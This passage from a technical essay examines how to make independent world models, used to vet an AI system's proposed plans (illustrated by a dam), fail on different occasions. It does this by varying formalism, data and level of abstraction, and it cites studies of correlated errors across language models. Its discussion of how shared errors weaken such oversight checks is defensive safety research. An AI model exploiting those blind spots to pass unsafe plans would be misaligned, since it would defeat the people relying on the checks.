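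The new version also lets users build large models from smaller ones. The Topos Institute's example uses one predator–prey model twice, for foxes and rabbits and then for rabbits and grass. This saves work, but two dam builders who both import a standard spillway from a library will share any mistake in it. The range of formalisms is still growing. *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab* (Cuffaro, 2026) describes work on connecting CatColab to software for ordinary and partial differential equations.

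*Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025) presents ULTIMATE, a framework for verifying sets of interdependent probabilistic models. It identifies how the models depend on one another and runs a suitable verification program for each task. Because ULTIMATE joins the models, an error in one can affect the results of others that depend on it.

ARIA's programme is investing in the extended Petri nets described above. ARIA reports that they are as expressive as *general stochastic hybrid systems* and can represent almost any physical process under computer control. A builder using such a language is unlikely to leave something out because the formalism can't express it, but may still forget to include it. An operator could still make two builders work differently within the language, for example by allowing one only plain places and transitions at first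 and requiring the other to begin with equations. But both builders would depend on the same software, Petrinaut, and perhaps on its AI assistant, which helps users put what they know about a subject into a model. If the assistant never mentions landslides, both builders may leave them out.

### Epidemic models

Epidemiologists have used two formalisms side by side for years. Compartmental models use equations to describe how people move between groups, such as susceptible, infectious and recovered, and assume that everyone in a group mixes evenly. Agent-based models can follow each person through home, school and work.

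In *Comparing large-scale computational approaches to epidemic modeling*, Ajelli, Gonçalves and colleagues (2010) made what they describe as the first side-by-side comparison of an agent-based model and a *metapopulation model*, which divides a country into connected local populations. They simulated a pandemic in Italy with both. *The effects of local homogeneity assumptions in metapopulation models of infectious disease* reports that the metapopulation model consistently produced more infections because it assumed even mixing within each local population. The difference was largest for people over 60, whose households and working habits differ most from the average. It also grew with R₀, the average number of people one infected person infects at the start of an epidemic.

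*Quantifying age-specific household contacts in Aotearoa New Zealand for infectious disease modelling* used the same transmission rates in a compartmental and an agent-based model. With an R₀ of 1.14 in the compartmental model, the agent-based epidemic was noticeably smaller and peaked later. An infected person in the agent-based model soon runs out of housemates to infect, whereas the compartmental model spreads those contacts over a much larger group. This matters a great deal when R₀ is close to 1, because a small drop in R₀ then makes the epidemic much smaller. In the simplest compartmental model, about 24 per cent of the population is infected when R₀ is 1.14, but only about 9 per cent when it is 1.05.

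Agent-based models also account for chance. *Testing, tracing and isolation in compartmental models* compares 14 infections in a town of 10,000 with 100,000 infections in a country of 70 million, which is the same proportion. The small outbreak may die out by chance, with a probability of about 16 per cent by a standard formula if R₀ is 1.14, but the large one will not. A compartmental model without randomness produces the same curve for both, but it is fast. More than a thousand of the paper's simulations ran in under a minute on a laptop.

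Changing the formalism therefore changes the answer, but often in a predictable direction, which limits the value of a second formalism under the either-may-veto rule. If the question is whether a plan keeps infections below what hospitals can handle, the compartmental model will usually be the first to veto it, and the agent-based model will add few vetoes. The agent-based model should be more useful for plans that the compartmental model can barely represent, such as isolating whole households. *Epidemiological models and COVID-19* (Iranzo and Pérez-González, 2021) similarly concludes that modellers have to choose between the two case by case.

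None of these comparisons measures shared error, because they test the models against each other rather than against a real epidemic. The New Zealand researchers gave both models the same transmission rates to isolate the effect of the formalism, so an error in those rates would make both models wrong.

Models that share a formalism can also disagree, sometimes only about the effects of a plan. *Comparison of two simulators for individual based models in HIV epidemiology* describes eight individual-based models of HIV in Yaoundé, Cameroon, four in each of two simulators. Two of the models agreed about the epidemic without any intervention but predicted different outcomes if people changed their behaviour. The researchers could not tell which was more reliable without more data. Similarly, two models of the dam could agree about ordinary nights but differ about the effects of a plan to open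 the gates.

### Physics and machine learning in weather forecasts

Weather forecasts are better evidence on shared error because forecasters soon find out what the weather was. Some forecasting models solve equations for the atmosphere, while others learn patterns from past weather. The learned models are not explicit world models that people can audit, but the two methods are about as different as they could be.

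In *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of three models on temperatures at sites around the UK from November 2024 to January 2025. MOGREPS-UK is the UK Met Office's detailed physics-based model. IFS and AIFS are both from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), but IFS is physics-based and AIFS is machine-learned. The researchers derived probabilities from the set of forecasts each model produces, then blended two models at a time, giving the more accurate one a weight of 80 per cent.

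Their measure of error is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which is lower when a forecast puts more probability close to the temperature that actually occurred. For a blend with weights w_i, they show that

$$\text{CRPS}_{\text{blend}} = \sum_i w_i\,\text{CRPS}_i - \sum_{i<j} w_i w_j\,C_{ij}$$

The first term is the average error of the models. C_ij measures how much the errors of models i and j differ, and is zero if they are identical, so the second term is the gain from diversity.

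Squared errors of ordinary forecasts follow the same pattern. If one forecast is 2 degrees too warm and another is 1 degree too cold, their squared errors average 2.5. Their midpoint is half a degree too warm, with a squared error of 0.25. If the second forecast is instead 1 degree too warm, the average is still 2.5, but the midpoint has a squared error of 2.25, which is higher than the better forecast's 1.

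For forecasts two days ahead, the gain from diversity, as a share of the blend's error, was as follows:

| Blend | Methods | Organisations | Gain from diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOGREPS-UK and AIFS | Physics and machine learning | Different | About 12% |
| MOGREPS-UK and IFS | Both physics | Different | About 11% |
| IFS and AIFS | Physics and machine learning | Same | About 9% |

Two physics-based models from different organisations had more diverse errors than a physics-based and a machine-learned model from the same organisation. When MOGREPS-UK was one of the pair, replacing a physics-based partner with a machine-learned one added only about one percentage point. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues suggest this is likely because the machine-learned model, AIFS, learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF produced using its physics-based model, IFS. AIFS's training data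 therefore reflected some of IFS's behaviour. In forecasts three days ahead, both ECMWF models tended to be too warm, while MOGREPS-UK had a different pattern of errors.

The organisation may not fully explain the shared error, some of which could come from the grids and altitude corrections rather than from ERA5. MOGREPS-UK works on a grid of about 2 kilometres, and the researchers adjusted its temperatures for altitude using local conditions. They took the forecasts from both ECMWF models on a much coarser grid and gave both the same fixed altitude correction.

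The blend of MOGREPS-UK and AIFS was more accurate than either model alone at every range from one to five days, and a blend of all three models did best overall. Even a less accurate model could contribute. The Met Office's coarser global model was worse than both ECMWF models over the UK, but blending it with them still beat the better of the two. However, the small differences in diversity between the pairs had little effect on the final accuracy, which depended mainly on how good the individual models were.

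A dam operator should be careful with these percentages because they describe average errors in temperature. A veto is valuable on the few nights when one model is badly wrong, and two models could have different everyday errors but miss the same extreme storm. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues looked separately at unusually cold and warm conditions, roughly the bottom and top tenth of temperatures, and the blend was best there too, but dangerous floods are much rarer than that.

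*AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compares wind forecasts from IFS and AIFS at more than 9,000 weather stations and finds that statistical correction removes much of the difference in skill. But equal accuracy does not show whether two models fail on the same days. The Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project may help answer this. According to *WP-MIP* (2026), it will collect physics-based, machine-learned and hybrid forecasts from institutions on six continents. With that many models, researchers could compare pairs that differ only in method with pairs that differ only in origin.

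### When an AI system writes both models

An operator with AI builders can ask the same system for an equation model and a Petri net with little effort. ARIA's original plan included AI systems that extract mathematical models from scientific papers and others that help people fill probabilistic models with data. For the second kind, the plan cited work by Lionel Wong and colleagues on translating ordinary language into probabilistic programs. But if an AI system extracts the same equation from the same paper for both models, the Petri net will be a translation of the equation. The AI may even work out the equations first without being asked.

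The programming experiments give some reason to worry about this. In Nogueira and colleagues' data, using a single programming language reduced the benefit of voting much less than using a single AI model did. Varying the formalism should have a larger effect than varying the programming language, because different formalisms require different facts. But none of the epidemic or weather comparisons above tested world models built by language models, so they do not show how large the effect would be.

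An operator could measure the effect by extending the earlier idea of having an AI system write many models and counting their failures on demands with known answers. This time, the AI would write a hundred models in each formalism from the same description of the dam. If pairs with one model of each kind fail together less often than the average for pairs in a single formalism, assigning different formalisms has helped. (To avoid overstating the benefit, the operator should count only pairs of two different models, since a model always fails together with itself.)

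The operator should also create a third group, in which the AI writes equations first and then translates them into a Petri net. If the Petri nets it wrote from scratch fail on the same demands as the translated ones, the AI is probably thinking in equations either way. A different AI system or a person would then be a better choice to write the second model.

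## Assigning different data

In the dam example, a water balance and a discrete-event model both showed a dangerous plan to be safe because they took their inflow from the same misleading river gauge. Different data might have saved the town, and an operator can provide it in three ways. The first is to split one dataset, for instance by giving one builder the gauge's even years and the other its odd years. The second is to have the builders use different sources, such as gauges maintained by different agencies. The third is to have them measure different physical quantities, such as the river's level and rainfall in the hills above it. Splitting one dataset gains little or nothing, while the other two methods can help a lot, and the arithmetic of averages explains most of the difference.

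### What an average can gain

Data mostly enter a world model as numbers, such as tonight's inflow. Suppose M builders each estimate the inflow and the operator averages their estimates. Each error has mean zero and variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are M variances of σ² and M(M − 1) covariances of ρσ², and dividing the sum by M divides its variance by M²:

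$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average})=\frac{M\sigma^2+M(M-1)\rho\sigma^2}{M^2}=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

Adding builders shrinks only the second term. If ρ is 0.5, a second builder cuts the variance by a quarter, and no number of builders can cut it by more than half.

If the errors were unrelated, the variance would be σ²/M. Dividing σ² by the actual variance therefore gives the number of builders with unrelated errors who would do equally well:

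$$M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

This *effective number* can't exceed 1/ρ. When ρ is 0.5, ten builders are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) credit the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish and apply it to AI systems.

Verdicts have a similar limit. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, consider models that are each right with probability α and whose errors depend partly on a common factor, such as how confusing the night's weather is. If ρ is the correlation this factor produces between the models' underlying tendencies to fail, then even the best way of combining infinitely many verdicts is wrong with probability

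$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are right 80 per cent of the time, with ρ at 0.5, that is 12 per cent. The limit concerns getting verdicts right in both directions. Under the either-may-veto rule, false clearances in this setting keep getting rarer as models are added, at the cost of more false alarms, because no night is certain to fool every builder. The landslides in the earlier example did fool every builder.

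### Splitting one dataset

Suppose a gauge's record contains n readings with unrelated random errors of variance s², and the builder only needs their mean. With the whole record, the variance of that mean is s²/n. If the operator divides the record equally among M builders, each has n/M readings, so the variance of each builder's mean rises to Ms²/n. The builders share no readings, so ρ is 0 and averaging divides the variance by M again:

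$$\frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{Ms^2}{n}=\frac{s^2}{n}$$

The gain is exactly zero. In fact, the average of the M means is the same number as the mean of the whole record.

Splitting the data can look better when either builder can veto a plan. Suppose the dam overflows if more than 11 million cubic metres arrive, and an estimate from the whole record has a standard error of 0.5 million. If the true inflow is 12 million, one builder with all the data wrongly clears the plan 2.3 per cent of the time. Two builders with half the data each have a standard error of 0.71 million, and both wrongly clear it only 0.6 per cent of the time. But on a safe night with an inflow of 10 million, at least one of them blocks the plan 15 per cent of the time, compared with 2.3 per cent for the single builder.

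The operator could instead give one builder all the data and block any plan for which the estimate exceeds 10.75 million. False clearances would again be 0.6 per cent, but false alarms would be only 6.7 per cent. Splitting the data therefore acts only as a safety margin, and it causes more false alarms than setting the margin directly.

A simple mean from a small sample is at least as likely to be too high as too low, but more flexible models can err consistently in one direction when data are scarce. Suppose a builder treats the largest flood on record as the largest possible. If every year is equally likely to bring the largest flood, next year's will break a 20-year record with probability 1/21, or about 5 per cent. If four builders get five years each, next year's flood will exceed any given builder's maximum with probability 1/6, or about 17 per cent. All four maximums tend to be too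 low, so averaging them doesn't correct the error. Letting any builder veto the claim that a flood is impossible amounts to using the highest of the four, which is the same 20-year maximum that one builder with the whole record would have found.

Nixon and colleagues found in 2020 that a group of neural networks trained on subsets of a dataset was no more accurate than one network trained on all of it, according to *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021). *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) compares many methods of making the networks in a group differ. Few improved on simply training the networks separately, unless the researchers also had an additional source of data.

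### Using different sources

All the readings from one gauge share that gauge's bias, which might come from a badly set zero mark or a silted channel. Let β² be the variance of this bias across the gauges that the operator might have installed. The mean of n readings then has these error variances:

| Data | Variance of the combined estimate |
|---|---|
| One gauge, one builder | β² + s²/n |
| One gauge, record split between two builders | β² + s²/n |
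| Two gauges with unrelated biases, n/2 readings each | β²/2 + s²/n |

The total number of readings is the same in every row. If the bias is typically 1 million cubic metres and the averaged noise 0.2 million, the typical error is 1.02 million with one gauge and 0.73 million with two. A thousand more readings from the first gauge could not reduce the error this much, because they would not reduce that gauge's bias.

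The biases have to be unrelated. If they have correlation r, β²/2 becomes β²(1 + r)/2, and at r = 1 the second gauge is no better than more readings from the first. Sources with different names may still have a common origin. Two agencies might calibrate their gauges against the same reference, or fill gaps in their records with the same software. In the weather comparison described earlier, the machine-learned model had trained on a reconstruction of past weather produced partly by the physics-based model it was paired with.

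Varying only the less important data is not enough either. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) trained different kinds of model on the same data and found that their errors were always positively correlated. Models with only partly overlapping inputs also made similar errors when the shared inputs were highly predictive. If two dam builders use the same river gauge, giving one of them wind measurements as well will probably not make the two very different.

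Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues carried out the most informative experiment on training data, though it concerns image recognition and is five years old. They studied 82 models in all, pairing a standard network, ResNet-50, with models that differed in random starting point, settings, architecture, training objective or dataset. The main comparison used only models that classified between 74 and 78 per cent of images correctly. The more the training differed, the more often exactly one of the two models was right.

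Changing the dataset also changed which subjects each model was good at. ResNet-50 did better on nature, while CLIP, trained on a separately collected set of images with text, did better on man-made things. Changing only the architecture produced no such pattern. ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.5 per cent, and ALIGN, another model trained on different data, had 75.5 per cent. Together they reached 83.4 per cent, removing about three in ten of ResNet-50's errors. But the pairs with the most different errors tended to differ in both dataset and training objective, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from the data.

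### Measuring different quantities

Reactor engineers go further and make parts of a safety system respond to different physical variables, which they call *functional diversity*. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for the UK EPR reactor lists thermal power, temperature and coolant pressure among the variables that the protection system processes. In a functionally diverse system, one program might trigger a shutdown when the temperature is too high, and another when the pressure is too high. Aircraft similarly carry instruments that use different physical principles to estimate speed or altitude.

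These programs can still fail together, because an emergency that is hard to recognise from the temperature may also be hard to recognise from the pressure. Littlewood and colleagues show this with the same formula as for two builders using two methods, except that one difficulty function depends only on the pressure and the other only on the temperature. Even if the programs fail independently in any particular emergency, the probability that both fail includes the covariance of the two difficulties.

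The covariance would be zero if pressure and temperature varied independently, but in a real reactor they don't. It could also be zero by coincidence, but an engineer who relied on that would need evidence. Collecting it means observing joint failures, which is about as hard as testing the whole system from scratch.

For the dam, suppose that storms occur on 5 per cent of nights, and that the river gauge and the rain radar each mislead the models that use them in a fifth of storms. Two models that use the same gauge are wrong together on 1 per cent of nights. A gauge model and a radar model that fail independently within storms are wrong together on 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.2 per cent, of nights. This is a fifth of the rate for two gauge models, but twenty times the 0.01 per cent that the operator would get by multiplying the two models' overall failure rates of 1 per cent.

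The argument for functional diversity is strongest for faulty measurements, as in this example. In their later review, Littlewood and colleagues warn that it does not extend to design faults in the programs that process the measurements. If both dam builders assume that the gates always open, having one use a gauge and the other a radar won't correct that assumption.

Different inputs may still reduce design faults indirectly by making the builders think about different things. To turn rainfall into inflow, the radar builder must model how water runs off the hills, and might notice that a slope is unstable. That builder could also make new mistakes, such as overlooking that frozen ground sheds much more water than dry soil. Littlewood and colleagues consider functional diversity good practice because it can make builders think differently, provided that nobody takes it as proof of independence.

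*Data diversity* is another, much cheaper technique, in which engineers feed slightly different inputs to identical copies of a program. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of Tandem computers, which ran two loosely synchronised copies of their software and survived 82 per cent of software failures. When Ammann and Knight retried failed runs of the student missile programs described earlier with slightly altered inputs, the chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99 per cent, depending on the mistake in the program. A dam operator could rerun a model with the inflow a few per cent higher. This would expose an error that affects only a narrow range of inflows, but it would not reveal that the model leaves out gate failure, because the model does so at every inflow.

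### AI builders that have read the same things

AI companies train their language models on much of the same public text. AI builders modeling the dam may therefore share facts and assumptions, whatever data the operator provides. AI-written programs often failed together even when different companies' models wrote them, and language models also share errors about facts and quantities.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On one set of about 14,000 questions, pairs drawn from 71 models agreed 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set of about 12,000 questions, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random. Two models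 agreed more if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. They also agreed more if both were accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, likewise finds that mistakes become more similar as models improve.

Those models are now old (one was a version of Llama 3.2). The measure also has a drawback for our purposes because it concerns which wrong answer the models choose, not how often both are wrong. A dam model can give only two verdicts, so two models that are both wrong always agree.

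It is also unclear how often models with nothing in common would agree, because some questions are harder than others and some wrong answers are more tempting. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) analysed the same two leaderboards with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

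But the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' mistakes. When they included only OpenAI's models, those models looked unrelated, because the analysis attributed every mistake they shared to the question being hard. When they added other companies' models, the correlation between OpenAI's models reappeared. Jo and colleagues can't tell whether the models in the first set are different or so alike that the analysis can't detect it. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can attribute any pattern of shared errors to the questions.

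The operator faces the same danger whether two builders share a false belief or merely find the same nights hard to model, because their models approve the same dangerous plan in either case. The dispute matters mainly for choosing a remedy, because different training data might remove a false belief but may not make a hard night easier to model.

### Forecasts and rough estimates

A world model has to predict things that nobody can look up, so forecasts are a closer comparison than exam questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events whose outcomes were already known. The error was the model's probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions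 whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the formula above, three such models are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones.

Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single oracle with some noise, but the correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because every forecaster's error is measured against the same outcome. Two forecasters could choose probabilities at random, independently of each other and of events, with a mean of 50 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 points. If half the events happen, the outcome has a variance of 0.25, which is also the covariance of the forecasters' errors. Each error has a variance of 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29, so the correlation is 0.25 ÷ 0.29 = 0.86. This is higher than the correlation between the AI models' errors, even though the two forecasters' choices are unrelated.

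The 0.77 figure does show how little averaging the three models would gain, because no average can remove the part of the error that comes from the outcome. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a shared fault. Spiro suggests overlapping training text, similar fine-tuning and similar architectures as possible causes, but does not try to separate them. The models are from 2024. All three received the same background information, so the study doesn't test the effect of different data.

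Fortuna and Bertalanič studied Fermi estimates, which are rough estimates of quantities such as the litres of water a city uses in a day. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open-weight models and measured errors in powers of ten. They averaged each model's errors on each question over hundreds of attempts. The correlation between two models' average errors was 0.83.

A few questions with enormous or tiny answers inflate that figure, which falls to between 0.64 and 0.67 on more robust measures. This study also addresses a version of the problem in Spiro's study. All the models guessed too high for small quantities and too low for large ones, which by itself makes their errors correlated. With that trend removed, the correlation was still between 0.60 and 0.69.

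Individual answers are noisier than averages, so they correlate less. The correlation was 0.59 between two answers from different models and 0.91 between two from the same model. Thirty answers from different models are therefore worth about 1.7 uncorrelated ones, and thirty from the same model about 1.1. In practice, teams of thirty copies of one model reduced the typical error by less than 2 per cent. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced it by 6.6 per cent compared with single-model teams, but no mixture beat the best model. The models were small (at most 72 billion parameters), and stronger ones might answer more questions correctly.

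Newer models can share errors too, on a task closer to a builder's work. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) asked AI models to guess the coefficients of statistical models, which express how strongly each variable affects the result. A dam builder makes a similar guess when estimating how much an hour of rain adds to the inflow. Over 34 coefficients, the errors of Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models had pairwise correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. The two Gemini models' errors were only slightly more correlated with each other than with Claude's.

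Part of this came from a common misreading of the task. The coefficient should describe a variable's effect with the others held fixed, but the AI models tended to describe how the result varies with that variable on its own. Removing this component lowered the correlations on real datasets with overlapping variables, but not on a randomised test. In a dam model, an AI system that makes this mistake could count the same water twice, once as rain and once as a rising river, and a second AI system would probably do the same.

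### Whether the training text is to blame

Some researchers blame the training text for errors that models share. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models from competing companies about 300 writing systems, found that they erred in almost the same directions, and attributes this to text that all the models learned from. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the general idea to Bommasani and colleagues, who proposed in 2022 that AI systems with common components or training data tend to fail the same people.

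None of the comparisons above can confirm it, because they used finished models whose training data the researchers did not control. Kim and colleagues could include company and architecture in their analysis, but not training data. Fortuna and Bertalanič note that similar text, peculiarities of the questions and mistakes in the answer key would all produce correlated errors. They found probable mistakes in 5.5 per cent of the answers, too few to be the main cause. They also note that people's estimates drift towards the middle in a similar way, so that error, at least, might arise without shared text.

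Two experiments did change what models learned from. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. If the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct one 59 per cent of the probability, where 50 would mean no preference. If the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, it gave the correct one 49 per cent. (One false rule of a different kind did lose out to the truth, and Krestnikov can't fully explain why.)

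Krestnikov did not measure whether separately trained models share errors, but the result suggests how they could. Scattered mistakes in the training text may partly cancel out, while a mistake that many authors make in the same way remains. If engineering textbooks all recommend a spillway formula that fails at high water, giving each AI system different textbooks would not prevent them all from learning it.

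Training an existing model further on different material may not change much either. To study why language models give such similar answers to open-ended requests, Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned a model on about a thousand examples, including one that compared time to a sandwich. When they then asked for a metaphor about time, 48 per cent of the model's answers still used a river. The model needed five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor before it started using it, but only one copy of a metaphor it was already likely to produce. They conclude that the sameness mostly comes from the original training. The experiment tested style, not errors of fact, but an operator who fine-tunes two copies of an AI system on different dam manuals should check that the manuals made a difference.

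To settle the question, someone would have to train language models by the same method on different text and count how often they fail on the same questions. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The image study by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues comes closest.

### When new data outweigh old assumptions

Even if AI builders do start from the same assumptions, good data can override them. Suppose each builder begins with a guess from its training, with an error variance of τ², and then receives data with an error variance of s². To minimise the error of the combined estimate, the builder gives the data a weight of

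$$w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

and the guess a weight of 1 − w. The resulting error has variance w²s² + (1 − w)²τ², which simplifies to τ²s²/(τ² + s²). Now give two builders separate data with unrelated errors. Only their initial guesses are related, with correlation r, so the covariance of their final errors is (1 − w)²rτ². Dividing this by the variance gives

$$\rho=r(1-w)$$

The common assumptions matter less when the data deserve more weight. In the table, r is 0.96, the lowest of the correlations between AI models' guessed coefficients, and the weights are invented.

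| What the builders estimate | Weight on the data | Correlation of final errors | What two builders are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow through an open gate, measured weekly | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.9 |
| Inflow in an extreme flood, seen twice | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.1 |
| Chance of a landslide, never recorded | 0 | 0.96 | 1.0 |

Separate data thus make the builders most independent about quantities that are often measured, which are seldom the ones that cause a town to flood. The formula overestimates this independence if an AI builder trusts its initial guess too much, because the error the builders share then has more weight.

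An operator with a limited budget should therefore spend it on data about quantities that the builders would otherwise guess. A second river gauge that works only in ordinary weather adds little, but the operator could learn how often gates jam from the repair logs of several similar dams. One builder could have the logs from some of the dams and the other builder the rest. This split can help if each dam has its own quirks, since the two sets of logs are then different sources. Where no data exist, as with the landslide, the operator has to lower r instead, for instance by asking a geologist who has walked the hillside.

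## Assigning different levels of abstraction

Two people who model a dam from separate data may overlook the same thing if their models are equally detailed. The dam's operator could ask one for a model that fits on a page and the other for a simulation of every gate. The short model leaves things out on purpose. The simulation needs many numbers and a lot of code, so its builder has more chances to enter a wrong value or make a programming mistake. The omissions and the mistakes will often cause wrong predictions at different times.

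### What each kind of model tends to get wrong

This example uses a larger dam, whose reservoir holds 100 million cubic metres and now contains 80 million. Up to 3 million more will flow in each hour for the next 12 hours. The AI proposes opening three of the dam's four gates, each of which releases half a million an hour.

One builder writes a detailed simulator that follows the water level at hundreds of points and the movement of each gate. The simulated gates open on command in every run, so storage reaches at most 80 + 36 − 18 = 98 million and the plan passes. The other builder represents the total release as a single number and asks the dam's engineers how low it could go. They say a gate sometimes sticks, which would cut the release to 1 million an hour. Storage could then reach 80 + 36 − 12 = 104 million, so this builder's model rejects the plan.

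On another night, the simulator might detect a danger that the coarse model misses. The coarse model treats the reservoir as a flat pool, but a strong wind can pile water up against the dam and push some over the top even when the total is well below 100.

Davis and Bigelow (1998), who built combat models at the research institute RAND, argue in *Experiments in Multiresolution Modeling (MRM)* that detailed models often omit things that coarser ones include. Resolution, their word for level of detail, has several components, such as the size of the objects in a model, the processes that affect them and the time step, and a model can be detailed in one but coarse in another. For example, detailed combat simulations often follow a script that fixes in advance when each unit moves and fights, so they leave out a commander's decision to retreat from a losing battle. Some coarser models include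 that decision, which can matter more than the performance of individual tanks.

Bigelow had met a similar problem when estimating the US Air Force's budget for spare parts. A detailed model handled about 99 per cent of parts adequately, and staff dealt with the exceptions by hand. But the total of its estimates was completely wrong as a budget, because the exceptions determined most of the answer. They changed from month to month, the usual remedy was to buy more of the part, and the Air Force had to set the budget two or three years ahead.

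Detail also makes a model harder to test. If the operator tries three values for each uncertain number, a coarse model with four such numbers needs 81 runs to cover every combination, while a simulator with forty needs about 12 billion billion. Davis and Bigelow add that detail gives the builder a place to record information but can't create it. They write that multiplying a new weapon's expected weight by a historical cost per pound often gives a better cost estimate than adding up guesses for hundreds of components.

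### Proving that a coarse model allows enough

Engineers who verify software can rule out some of a coarse model's omissions by making it a *sound over-approximation* of the detailed model. This means that the coarse model allows every behaviour the detailed model can show, and possibly others. *Probabilistic Program Abstractions* (2017) explains that to prove a program never reaches a bad state, it is enough to prove that its over-approximation never reaches a state that represents a bad one.

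The proof usually relies on a *simulation relation*, which pairs each detailed state s with one or more coarse states a that represent it. (Nobody has to run a simulation.) The starting states must form a pair, and each later step must preserve the pairing:

$$s\,R\,a \ \text{ and }\ s\to s' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a\to a' \ \text{ and }\ s'\,R\,a' \ \text{ for some } a'$$

Whenever the detailed model can take a step, the coarse model can take a matching step, after which their states still correspond. *A family of abstract interpretations for static analysis of concurrent higher-order programs* (2011) proves this for a class of programs by checking each possible kind of step. Since each step preserves the correspondence, so does a run of any length.

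For the dam, the coarse state can be a single number U, an upper limit on storage. It corresponds to every simulator state whose total storage is at most U, regardless of the gates and waves. Each hour, the coarse model raises U by 3 − 1 = 2 million. In the simulator, inflow is at most 3 million and outflow is 1.5 million, so storage rises by at most 1.5 million and stays below the new U. After 12 hours, U has risen from 80 to 104 million, which proves that no run of the simulator can exceed 104 million in that time.

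Both models must receive the same plan for this to work. *On Abstraction-Based Controller Design With Output Feedback* (2020) shows that paired states then stay paired. Under certain conditions, a controller that is safe in the coarse model can therefore be adapted to control the detailed model safely.

The proof rules out mistakes in simplifying. It would reveal the error if the builder of the coarse model assumed a release of 1.6 million an hour when the simulator's gates can release only 1.5 million. But it compares one model with another, so it can't show that either describes the dam correctly.

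Suppose the AI responds to the veto by opening the fourth gate. The coarse model assumes that one gate sticks, which leaves a release of 1.5 million an hour, so it predicts a peak of 98 million. The simulator assumes that all four gates work and predicts 92 million. The new plan passes both checks, and the simulation relation still holds. But the true inflow limit is 4 million an hour, and both builders used a limit of 3 million that they took from the same river record.

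| Plan and events | Highest real total | Limit in the simulator | Limit in the coarse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three gates open, all work, inflow 3 | 98 | 98 | 104 |
| Three gates open, one sticks, inflow 3 | 104 | 98 | 104 |
| Four gates open, one sticks, inflow 4 | 110 | 92 | 98 |

In the last row, 10 million cubic metres of water flow over the top of the dam, although two models and a correct proof had indicated that the plan was safe.

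Dalrymple and colleagues hope to avoid this problem at level 4 of their scale by using the laws of physics as the detailed model. They argue that today's best theories are completely accurate in some domains, and that the main obstacle is the immense amount of computation required. Those laws would determine how fast water runs through an open gate, but not how much rain will fall or whether the gate has rusted, so the model must allow every possibility that measurements haven't ruled out.

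### A proof can make the second model redundant

If the coarse model over-approximates the simulator, every plan that is safe in the coarse model is also safe in the simulator, so the simulator never vetoes a plan that the coarse model clears. Under the either-may-veto rule, adding the simulator therefore prevents no false clearances, and the pair falsely clears plans at the same rate as the coarse model alone. An operator who wants two chances to catch a dangerous plan should not pair models related in this way.

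The detailed model can still reduce false alarms. The coarse model allows the inflow to stay at its peak for all 12 hours. If the forecast is 3 million an hour for six hours, then 2 million an hour for the next six, a detailed model that includes the stuck gate would give only 80 + 30 − 12 = 98 million with three gates open. The operator might then reasonably go ahead with the original plan.

Verification engineers often replay an alarm from a coarse model in a detailed one. If the alarm does not recur, they dismiss it and tighten the coarse model so that it no longer raises that alarm. This is safe only if the detailed model contains the danger that caused the alarm. If the detailed model is a simulator whose gates always open, this procedure would discard the only warning about a stuck gate.

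When different people have built the two models, a failed proof can be more useful than a successful one. Suppose the simulator's builder had included driftwood, which can cut the release from three gates to 0.8 million an hour. Storage in the simulator could then rise by 2.2 million in the first hour while U rises by only 2 million, so the proof would fail and the coarse model's builder would learn what was missing. This proof would not reveal the stuck gate, which only the coarse model includes, because an over-approximation can include extra behaviours. To find it, the builders would also have to attempt the proof in the other direction and examine everything in the coarse model that the simulator can't reproduce. Much of this would be harmless, such as a storm that never weakens, but it would include the stuck gate.

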